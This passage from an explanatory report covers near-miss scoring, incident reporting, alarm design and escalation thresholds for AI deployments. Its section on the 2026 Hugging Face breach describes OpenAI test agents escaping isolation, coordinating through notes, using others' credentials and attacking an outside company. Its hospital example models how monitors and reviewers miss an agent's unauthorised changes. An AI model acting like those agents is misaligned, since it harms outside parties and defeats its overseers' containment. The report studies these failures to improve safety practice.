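The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by setting up a programme to look for such warnings. Analysts take a real event and calculate how likely it was to end in damage to the reactor core (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024).

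Analysts can score a near miss at a nuclear plant with an event tree. The tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of power from the grid, and branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier works. Every path ends with the core either safe or damaged. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the totals for the paths that end in damage. To score a real event, the analyst treats the barriers that failed as certain to fail and gives the others their usual probability of failure, even if they worked during the event. The result is the conditional probability of core damage.

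When equipment is broken but no disturbance occurs, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a plant's normal risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, and it rises to 5 in 100,000 a year while a backup generator is broken. A three-month fault adds a quarter of the difference, or 1 in 100,000.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives three levels of risk.

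| Level | Probability of core damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Loss of grid power at South Texas 1, July 2024 (4 in 1,000,000) |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 | Storm at Duane Arnold, August 2020 (8 in 10,000) |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 | Corroded reactor vessel and other faults at Davis-Besse, 2002 (6 in 1,000) |

The threshold for counting a disturbance can be higher at some plants. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana in March 2024 scored 6 in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count.

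Nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC, and most of these turn out to be minor. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141, examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth, which the plant had not reported. In eight of the ten, equipment had been unable to do its job for between 92 days and a year, though no disturbance occurred. Most of this equipment was connected with backup diesel generators.

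Faults that overlap in time need special attention. In one of the NRC's examples, a generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked at any time since the last successful test. During that month, the plant had taken its other generator out of service for five days of maintenance. Neither fact looks alarming alone, but together they mean the plant had no working backup generator for those five days. The analysts search other reports from the same plant for such overlaps, though they can miss some because plants don't usually have to report the failure of one of several parallel systems.

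### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020 a line of thunderstorms with winds near 130 miles an hour hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The storm damaged all six of the plant's connections to outside power, and the reactor shut down automatically. Both backup generators worked. Debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water for one of them, but operators bypassed the strainer. They restored outside power after about 25 hours. Inspectors found no violations of more than minor significance.

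The plant's response was sound, but the NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) still put the probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000. In the most likely path to core damage, which accounted for about 35% of that probability, both generators would fail, then both high-pressure cooling systems, and operators would not restore power within 30 minutes. None of those failures happened, but they count toward the estimate because the plant had lost its outside power and depended on two generators, with no neighboring reactor to supply power.

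The score also depends on the model. Without the portable pumps and generators that US plants bought after the Fukushima disaster, the result would have been about ten times higher. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* gives a preliminary estimate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold for a significant precursor. The final analysis changed several assumptions. For example, it dropped the assumption that the core would be damaged if power stayed off for 72 hours, but it made the portable equipment three times as likely to fail as permanent equipment. The difference between 8 and 10 in 10,000 is small compared with the uncertainty in these assumptions, so it would be unwise to treat an event just below a threshold as safe.

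### Scoring an agent's near misses

The same method works for the software agent in the invented hospital. Suppose its supplier serves many hospitals, and at one of them a failed permission check lets the agent change live laboratory codes without approval. Three barriers remain. A monitor reads the agent's log, an engineer reviews the day's changes, and an automatic rollback restores the old codes if results stop reaching the sepsis model.

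The supplier estimates that the monitor misses such a change with probability 0.2, the reviewer with probability 0.3 and the rollback with probability 0.1. The monitor missed only 10% of the planted tasks in its earlier test, but the supplier assumes that changes which get past the permission check are harder to recognise. With the permission check held as failed, the probability of lasting harm is

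$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.006$$

If the supplier records 40 such events a year across all its customers, it should expect 0.24 cases of lasting harm a year, or about one every four years.

| What happens after the permission check fails | Probability | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches the change | 0.8 | 32 |
| The monitor misses it and the reviewer catches it | 0.14 | 5.6 |
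| Both miss it and the rollback works | 0.054 | 2.2 |
| All three fail and patients suffer lasting harm | 0.006 | 0.24 |

The near misses let the supplier check its estimates without waiting for an accident. If the estimates are right, it should see about two rollbacks a year. If it sees six, the monitor or the reviewer is probably doing worse than estimated, because six or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of years.

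Overlapping faults matter here as they do in a power plant. If the monitor is down for an update when the permission check fails, the probability of harm rises from 0.006 to 0.03. If the two faults overlap in four of the 40 events, expected harm rises from 0.24 to 0.34 a year. The supplier can avoid most of this extra risk by pausing the agent whenever the monitor is off.

Scores also help rank events. A change that the monitor missed and the reviewer caught scores 0.03, while one that only the rollback stopped scores 0.1 and deserves the most thorough investigation. But adding up the scores would overstate the danger. The year's near misses would total about 0.58, more than twice the expected harm, because the method counts the barriers that failed and leaves out those that worked.

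The calculation assumes that the three barriers fail independently, which is doubtful if, for example, the reviewer relies on the monitor's summary. The supplier also can't copy the NRC's thresholds and has to set its own according to how bad the harm could be. The NRC would class a reactor event with a score of 0.006 as a significant precursor, but core damage could harm far more people than one wrong code table.

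### Confidential reports and flight data

Scoring near misses is useful only if someone records them, and the person who knows most about an event may be the one who made the mistake. US aviation faced this problem in December 1974, when a Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain for the same reason. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

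The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the reports began going to NASA, the US space agency, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's analysts read each report, call the reporter if they need more detail, remove identifying information, and publish warnings and a searchable database. The programme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

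Pilots who report also get limited immunity, which gives them a reason to come forward. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported the event to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

A hospital could use a similar arrangement for events that never show up in its logs. A nurse who ignored an alert for two hours and then found the patient getting worse just in time may not want to tell her manager. Automated monitoring misses many problems that people notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

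Voluntary reports can't show how often an event happens, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. Airlines therefore also routinely download recorder data from ordinary flights, and software flags any flight that crossed a preset limit, for example by flying too fast on the final approach. Where pilots have a union, often only a union representative can identify the crew and ask them what happened. The FAA has agreed not to use data from approved programmes to punish pilots, except for crimes or deliberate acts.

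These programmes also record uneventful flights, so analysts can calculate how often a problem occurs. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that about 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, meaning the speed, height or descent rate is outside set limits close to the ground. Airlines normally require pilots to abandon such an approach, but pilots landed anyway in about 97% of cases. Voluntary reports would be unlikely to reveal this, because landing from an unstable approach had become too ordinary to report.

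The invented hospital already gets a rate for its agent in this way, by counting blocked changes per 10,000 tasks.

### The dispute over Heinrich's triangle

Many safety programmes assume that reducing minor events will also prevent serious ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he wrote that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the minor events at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion.

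Critics doubt both the numbers and the conclusion. The safety engineer Fred Manuele looked for the records behind Heinrich's ratio and could not find them. The ratio also varies between kinds of accident. A fall from a roof is more likely to kill someone than a paper cut is, so a site can lower its injury rate by preventing paper cuts without reducing the risk of a fatal fall. This is consistent with BP's experience at Texas City, where injury rates improved before the explosion.

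However, a 2018 study by Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore of more than 25,000 US mining establishments over 13 years found that those with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death later. The shape of the triangle depended on how the researchers defined severity. The study suggests that minor injuries can reveal something about how well a mine manages safety, but it doesn't prove that preventing any particular minor injury prevents a death.

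The nuclear data show the danger of counting every event equally. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, the Duane Arnold storm and another loss of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. Preventing half of those 72 would cut the number of precursors by almost half but the total risk by less than a fifth.

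Studying a near miss helps prevent a serious accident if both arise from the same chain of causes. In the invented hospital, an unapproved change to the laboratory codes fits that description better than a slow alert does.

### How anomalies came to seem normal

An organisation can record its near misses carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints. Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle programme's second flight, and found more on later flights.

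The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the engineers had investigated the damage, run tests, calculated that the seal had a safety margin and concluded that the risk was acceptable. They had not simply broken the rules. Similar damage on later flights no longer seemed surprising, and each safe return made the next decision to fly easier. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The presidential commission on the accident put more weight on a flawed decision process, in which senior managers never learned of the engineers' objections.

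In April 1985 the main O-ring in one joint failed completely, and the backup ring was damaged too. A precursor analysis would have treated the main ring as failed and estimated how likely the backup was to hold. NASA imposed a formal restriction on launches because of the problem, but waived it for each later flight.

The safe flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if each flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, there would have been a 29% chance of completing 24 flights without one.

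The discussion on the night before Challenger's launch also left out exposure, the number of flights at each temperature. Engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued that cold made the O-ring seals less reliable, but the discussion compared only the flights with O-ring damage, whose temperatures showed no clear pattern. The commission later added the undamaged flights. O-rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 19°C or warmer and on all four at 17°C or colder. The air temperature at Challenger's launch was about 2°C.

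The invented hospital could make the same mistake with its data feed. Its plan calls for action if fewer than 95% of lactate results reach the model. Suppose the share stays at 93% for a month, nobody notices any harm, and a manager lowers the limit to 90% to stop the alarms. That is poor evidence for the new limit, because the diagnoses that would reveal missed cases may not have arrived yet. The hospital should require anyone who wants to lower a limit to show that the model still catches enough septic patients at the new level.

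### Separating reporting, use and harm

Public databases now collect thousands of AI incidents, mostly from news reports, and the counts are rising. But the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per exposure} \times \text{share reported}$$

The count could therefore rise because the systems became more dangerous, more people used them, or journalists took more interest. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate these three causes.

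The analyst starts with a precise question that names the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the harmful event and the period, then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. The best evidence is direct measurement, followed by estimates that combine partial sources, and then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases mainly provide a lower bound, since true harm can't be less than recorded harm.

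Comparing the trends gives four main categories.

| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Continued close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current strategy |

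If the evidence is too weak to tell, the case is unclassifiable. The categories describe only the direction of change, so a "mitigating" case can still involve a large and growing number of victims.

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on US conversations in which people sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimated that harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Exposure, the total number of conversations seeking such support, grew from about 4 million to 12 million. The share that were harmful therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, so the case counts as mitigating.

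Matching reports in one database rose much faster, from eight to 77, but many were duplicates or general stories about the risk. After removing those, the team found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Much of the increase came from repeated coverage, so the raw count could exaggerate the rise in danger.

The estimate that harm is falling is less certain than it looks. The team had no direct count of harmful conversations, so they estimated exposure from the number of chatbot users and multiplied it by the share of bad responses that OpenAI had reported for its own models. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's figures, which the team applied to every other company's chatbot. Their own simulation gave the "mitigating" label a probability of only 59%, with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

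The method also handles reporting habits indirectly, by assuming that biases stay the same between periods and so cancel out. That assumption fails if press attention suddenly grows. The method works poorly for deliberate attacks because attackers don't publish their failed attempts, and the team could not classify either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Pan and colleagues are more cautious about incident stories that lack exposure data, and use them only to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

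A supplier with complete logs has an easier job. If gate failures rise from 40 to 60 a year while the number of tasks doubles, the failure rate per task falls by a quarter, but expected harm rises from 0.24 to 0.36 cases a year.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured the agents' hacking ability and were supposed to run in isolation. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents were trying to solve their test tasks, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

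The attack itself was an accident in the safety engineer's sense, since it harmed an outside company. The precursors came earlier.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training runs try to get files they cannot reach, and begin leaving notes for one another on an internal service |
| 26 May | Agents have gained internet access that OpenAI did not intend; around this time an internal team sees some of this access and some of the notes |
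| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The internal service goes down; responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it, shut it down and withdraw the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
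| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it with the attack and tells Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion by itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI detected the incident 11 days after the agents got out and at least six days after the attack ended.

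According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight makes the important signals easier to pick out from the many that lead nowhere. This is one reason the NRC scores events by fixed rules, before anyone knows whether an accident will follow.

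A precursor review in late May would have treated the isolation as failed and asked what else could stop the agents from reaching an outside company. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for its hacking tests. The NRC's method counts equipment as unavailable whatever the reason, even planned maintenance, so the review would have counted those safeguards as unavailable too. The agents had also already used other people's credentials on Hugging Face in May, during training. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity of 26 May was connected with the July attack, but a reviewer could have seen from that activity alone that agents would use accounts without permission.

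The reviewer would then have asked how long the isolation had been unreliable, which other tests depended on the same service, and how many agents used it. Nobody could have given precise probabilities, but rough ones might have helped. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. If one agent in 1,000 would attack an outside system by itself, a group of 1,200 would be expected to include at least one, and the danger is greater when agents share what they learn.

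The responders should have asked the same questions, with more urgency, after the alert of 27 June. They correctly identified the source of the activity, but that did not show the activity was safe. Unusual network activity may have seemed normal in a hacking test, although the report does not establish that the on-call staff let it continue for this reason. A fixed rule could have required them to stop any test in which agents acted outside their assigned environment, and to keep it stopped until someone had assessed the remaining barriers.

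The most important question at the restart on 7 July was whether the repairs had removed the hazard, which was that an agent could reach outside systems without permission, or only the fault that responders had found. Other weaknesses could remain after that fault was repaired, and the agents found one within a day. A reviewer could have demanded an independent test of the isolation before the restart, or at least that the agents with the strongest hacking skills stay offline until OpenAI understood how they had been cooperating. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance at that time, though an internal team had seen messages on it in May.

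It is harder to say whether such a review would have prevented the attack. A reactor's event tree uses decades of data about pumps and valves, while OpenAI had no comparable data on groups of cooperating agents. A cautious reviewer might still have stopped the tests, since the main downside was delay.

Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's account of the warnings. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So their analysis covers the attack but not the decisions in May and June that a precursor review would examine first. In the NRC's nuclear programme, the regulator chooses which events to analyse, has a second analyst check the work, gives the plant 30 days to comment, and publishes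 the detailed analysis even if no harm occurred.

Sidhu and colleagues say that AI has no widely adopted system of this kind for near misses. They also note that the EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, so a mandatory report would usually come too late to serve as a warning.

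## Deciding when a case goes to a person

OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack but let the hacking test continue. An alert is of little use unless the person who receives it knows what to do and has the authority to do it, so a deployer should decide on the response and assign the authority before the first alert arrives.

### The ladder of responses

A monitored system can respond to a worrying case in five ways, from storing a record to shutting down. Each response interrupts more work than the one before, so it needs stronger evidence or a more serious hazard. The invented hospital might divide authority over these responses as follows.

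| Step | Sepsis model | Software agent | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Store a low score | Record a change to the test copy | The software |
| Warn | Alert the nurse | Tell the engineer about a burst of errors | The software, within limits its owner has set |
| Ask for confirmation | Ask the nurse to confirm that she has examined the patient | Ask for approval of a live change | The nurse or engineer on duty |
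| Hold | Withhold a score that lacks key inputs and send a nurse instead | Suspend the task | The software can impose a hold, but only a person can lift it |
| Stop | Switch off the model and screen every patient | Withdraw the agent's credentials | Anyone in charge of a shift can stop it; a senior person must approve the restart |

Stopping a system should be easier than restarting it. A needless stop means a few hours of extra screening, while a premature restart exposes patients to the fault again. The clinical IT lead can therefore switch off the sepsis model at any hour without asking anyone, but only the physician in charge of patient safety can switch it back on.

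The hospital also needs a rule for when nobody answers an alert, because a septic patient gets sicker while it sits unread. After 15 minutes, say, the alert should go to the senior nurse on the ward, and then to a doctor. Waiting does little harm when no engineer responds to the agent's request, because the change doesn't happen.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company escalates cases in which ChatGPT users seem to be planning violence. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against a ban.

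In October 2026, OpenAI announced some milder steps. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI has not defined the warning signs it will look for.

### One case or a pattern

Escalating a case means passing one patient, task or user to someone who can deal with it, while escalating a pattern means passing a group of events to someone who can change the system. The lactate fault was a pattern, visible only in the share of results that reached the model. The IT lead was needed to repair the feed, but nurses still had to treat the patients.

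Decisions about single cases can also form a pattern. Suppose nurses dismiss 30 alerts in a week because the patients have just had surgery, which can raise the heart rate and temperature without any infection. Each dismissal may be right, but together they suggest that the model handles surgical patients badly. The hospital can detect such patterns by asking nurses to choose a reason for each dismissal and sending the model's owner a summary when one reason keeps coming up.

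In cases of violence, the pattern may be in one person's history. OpenAI notes that a message can look harmless by itself but worrying as part of a long conversation or several conversations. But someone has to read more of the user's private messages to see such a pattern.

Whoever sets the criteria should also review borderline cases in batches. In the summer of 2025, for example, OpenAI staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to go through about ten cases and decide when the company should contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*.

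### The cost threshold

How likely must sepsis be before a nurse should review the patient? Suppose the hospital judges that missing a septic patient is 50 times as bad as a needless review. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has sepsis. Leaving the patient alone has an expected cost of $50p$. A review is needless with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $1-p$. The review is worthwhile if

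$$50p > 1-p, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{1}{51} \approx 2\%$$

With a miss costing $C_m$ and a needless review costing $C_r$, the threshold is $C_r/(C_r+C_m)$.

The 64 patients the model flags each day have an average risk of 25%, far above the threshold. The other 436 average 0.9%, which is below it, but the earlier audit example placed three of the four daily misses among the 86 patients just under the model's cut-off. Those 86 have an average risk of 3.5%, which is above the threshold. Reviewing them would mean 83 needless reviews, but it would also find three septic patients, each worth 50 needless reviews, or 150 in total. By this rule, the nurses should therefore review 150 patients a day instead of 64.

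The result depends heavily on the ratio of 50, which is a value judgement that the hospital can't settle by measurement. At a ratio of 20, the threshold would be 4.8% and the 86 patients would no longer qualify. The formula also needs accurate probabilities. After the lactate fault, the model gave some septic patients scores that were too low, and no choice of ratio would have corrected those scores.

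The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every real case. If reviewers catch only 60% of them, a review prevents fewer misses and the threshold rises to 1/31, or 3.2%. Nor does the formula account for who is harmed by a needless escalation. A needless sepsis review takes some of a nurse's time, but a needless report to the police mostly harms the person reported. The formula also treats each case separately, even though every extra alert delays the others and may make staff take alerts less seriously.

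### How long an alert waits

Suppose one reviewer is on duty around the clock and each review takes ten minutes on average. The 64 alerts then take 640 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the reviewer is busy 44% of the time. That sounds comfortable, but alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. In a simple single-server queue, alerts arrive at random, review times vary at random around their average, and the reviewer takes the oldest alert first. If $\rho$ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, the average wait before a review starts is

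$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times 10 \text{ minutes}$$

With 64 alerts, the wait is 8 minutes. If the number doubles to 128, the reviewer is busy 89% of the time and the wait rises to 80 minutes.

The 150 daily reviews required under the cost threshold would take one reviewer 1,500 minutes, but a day has only 1,440, so the backlog would grow by about six patients a day. A second reviewer working from the same list would cut the average wait to about four minutes. But filling a second round-the-clock post takes about five full-time staff, so the lower threshold would add about five salaries.

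With only one reviewer, the hospital could review the 64 higher-risk patients first. They would wait 18 minutes on average, because the reviewer would almost always be in the middle of another case when their alerts arrived. About six of the lower-risk patients a day would get no review. That is better than taking everyone in order of arrival, which would make the higher-risk patients wait behind a growing backlog.

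The averages also hide busy periods. Suppose half of the 64 alerts arrive in the four hours after the morning blood tests. The reviewer can handle only 24 of those 32 in that time, so the last patient waits about 80 minutes, even though the reviewer is busy only 44% of the day. The hospital should therefore track waiting time, for example by counting the alerts that nobody has opened after 30 minutes.

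### Models that learn when to defer

A fixed threshold takes no account of who is better at judging a particular case. The older approach, which the engineer C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, is to let a model reject any case in which its confidence is too low. But a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for a person. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", in which a system learns from past decisions which cases people handle better. Put simply, it passes case $x$ to a person if

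$$P(\text{person correct} \mid x) - c > P(\text{model correct} \mid x)$$

where $c$ is the cost of the person's time, on the same scale as the probabilities.

If the sepsis model is 70% likely to be right about a patient with no lactate result, and a nurse who can see the patient is 90% likely to be right, the system should defer to the nurse. For a patient with an unusual blood count, the model may again be 70% likely to be right but the nurse only 65%. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send both patients to the nurse.

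Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a system of this kind on old medical records in 2023. It learned when to rely on an AI's reading of a mammogram and when to leave the decision to radiologists. Compared with standard UK practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and settle any disagreement, it produced 25% fewer false positives while missing the same share of cancers, and it cut the radiologists' workload by 66%. The researchers did not use it on patients during their care, so they could not see how radiologists would behave when they received only the cases it left to them.

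In 2024, Jean Alves and colleagues published a method that accounts for both unequal error costs and limited reviewer capacity. It estimates each reviewer's chance of error, then assigns cases so that nobody exceeds a set workload. In fraud detection, it lowered the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the best alternative. But the nine analysts on each team were simulated, and real analysts get tired and change their habits.

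The strongest clinical evidence comes from a simpler rule. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, with two readers for each mammogram, or to screening in which software scored the risk. In the software group, two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms and one read the rest, which cut the number of readings by 44%. At least one radiologist therefore still read every mammogram. The final results, published in January 2026, showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the software group, compared with 1.76 in the ordinary screening group.

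Learned deferral also needs maintenance, because it depends on records of how well people judged similar cases, and these go out of date when staff leave or the model changes. The system may also keep patients it should pass on, for example if it doesn't detect that a missing lactate result makes its estimate unreliable. A simple rule that sends cases with missing inputs to a nurse is a useful backup.

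### What alarm engineering knows

Refineries and power stations had too many alarms long before hospitals had AI. On 24 July 1994 a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and lightning started a fire, so staff shut down most of the plant. In the one unit that kept running, a valve was closed although the control room's display showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. About five hours after the trouble began, liquid overfilled a drum in the line to the flare, an outlet pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none fatally.

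The UK Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. The alarms were too numerous and poorly prioritised, and the displays did not help the operators see what was happening. Two management failures also contributed to the accident. The refinery had modified the drum's drainage without properly assessing the effects, and managers had kept the unit running despite the disruption.

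In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, published a guide to alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. It rates the average number of alarms per operator when a plant is running steadily.

| Average rate | Rating |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
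| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |

The American standard ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation first issued in 2009, uses similar limits. It treats about one alarm per ten minutes as acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage. An alarm flood begins when one operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in floods. The operators at Milford Haven received about 25 times as many alarms as it takes to start a flood.

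These limits don't transfer directly to a hospital, because a plant operator can deal with many alarms in seconds. One alert every ten minutes would take up all of the sepsis reviewer's time. A hospital should therefore set its limit in minutes of work rather than number of alerts.

The most useful rule in ISA-18.2 is its definition of an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. If a signal doesn't require the operator to act, it belongs in a log or on a chart. For each alarm, engineers write down the likely cause, the response, the consequences of not responding, and how much time the operator has. They then set the priority from the consequences and the time available, and usually aim to give only about 5% of alarms the highest priority.

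By this rule, the hospital's fast indicator for lactate results is an alarm, and a message that "input drift is high" becomes one only when someone has decided who should investigate and how. The rule also prevents floods of alarms. When the laboratory feed fails, the hospital should send the IT lead one alarm about the feed instead of warning nurses separately about every patient with a missing result.

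### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the account and human reviewers examined it. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged managers to alert the Canadian police, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone outside the company.

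On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people, six of them at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack.

In a letter to Canadian ministers explaining the decision, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, said the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its bar for a referral to the police. Accounts of the internal debate differ. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that two reviewers saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. The mother of a wounded girl says 12 employees were in favour of doing so, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026).

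A threshold that requires planning and imminence means fewer innocent people are reported, but it misses dangerous people who don't tell a chatbot where, how and when they will attack. Imminence is an especially poor test for attacks that take months to prepare. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* covers another Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that OpenAI had banned accounts seeking information about biological weapons and poisons without telling the police.

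The ban could also do little to prevent a shooting. It could only stop the user from getting help from ChatGPT through that account, and it meant OpenAI could no longer see what she wrote there. She opened a second account. OpenAI has a system to detect banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police had released her name.

O'Leary told the ministers that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months earlier. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user who has not mentioned a target, means or timing. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the refined criteria. She also promised a direct contact with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the software's thresholds.

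Her letter does not mention re-examining accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Any organisation that lowers a threshold should review the cases just below the old one, because some of them may still be dangerous. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon, Canada's AI minister, complained that he had seen no detailed plan for carrying out the promises. He wanted more clarity about how the human reviewers decide and how OpenAI applies its thresholds. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

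### Two hundred referrals without a baseline

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country, and no count of arrests or of the users or conversations that the referrals came from.

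The only rough baseline comes from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, who, according to Mint, put the earlier total at about 15 to 30 referrals a year. At 200 a quarter, the annual total would be about 800, at least 26 times as many. Lower criteria probably explain part of the rise, but more users or better detection could also have contributed. The figure doesn't show how many referrals were justified.

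OpenAI cited two news reports as evidence of the benefit. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but an arrest does not prove that an attack would have happened. Investigators should see both sides of a conversation, since the replies may change how a message reads.

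OpenAI can publish better figures. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists exactly 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but has not said which numbers the report will include. To judge the new criteria, outsiders would need the number of cases reviewed, the number referred and what the police found. They would also need an audit of a random sample of the cases reviewers dismissed.

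### The case against a lower bar

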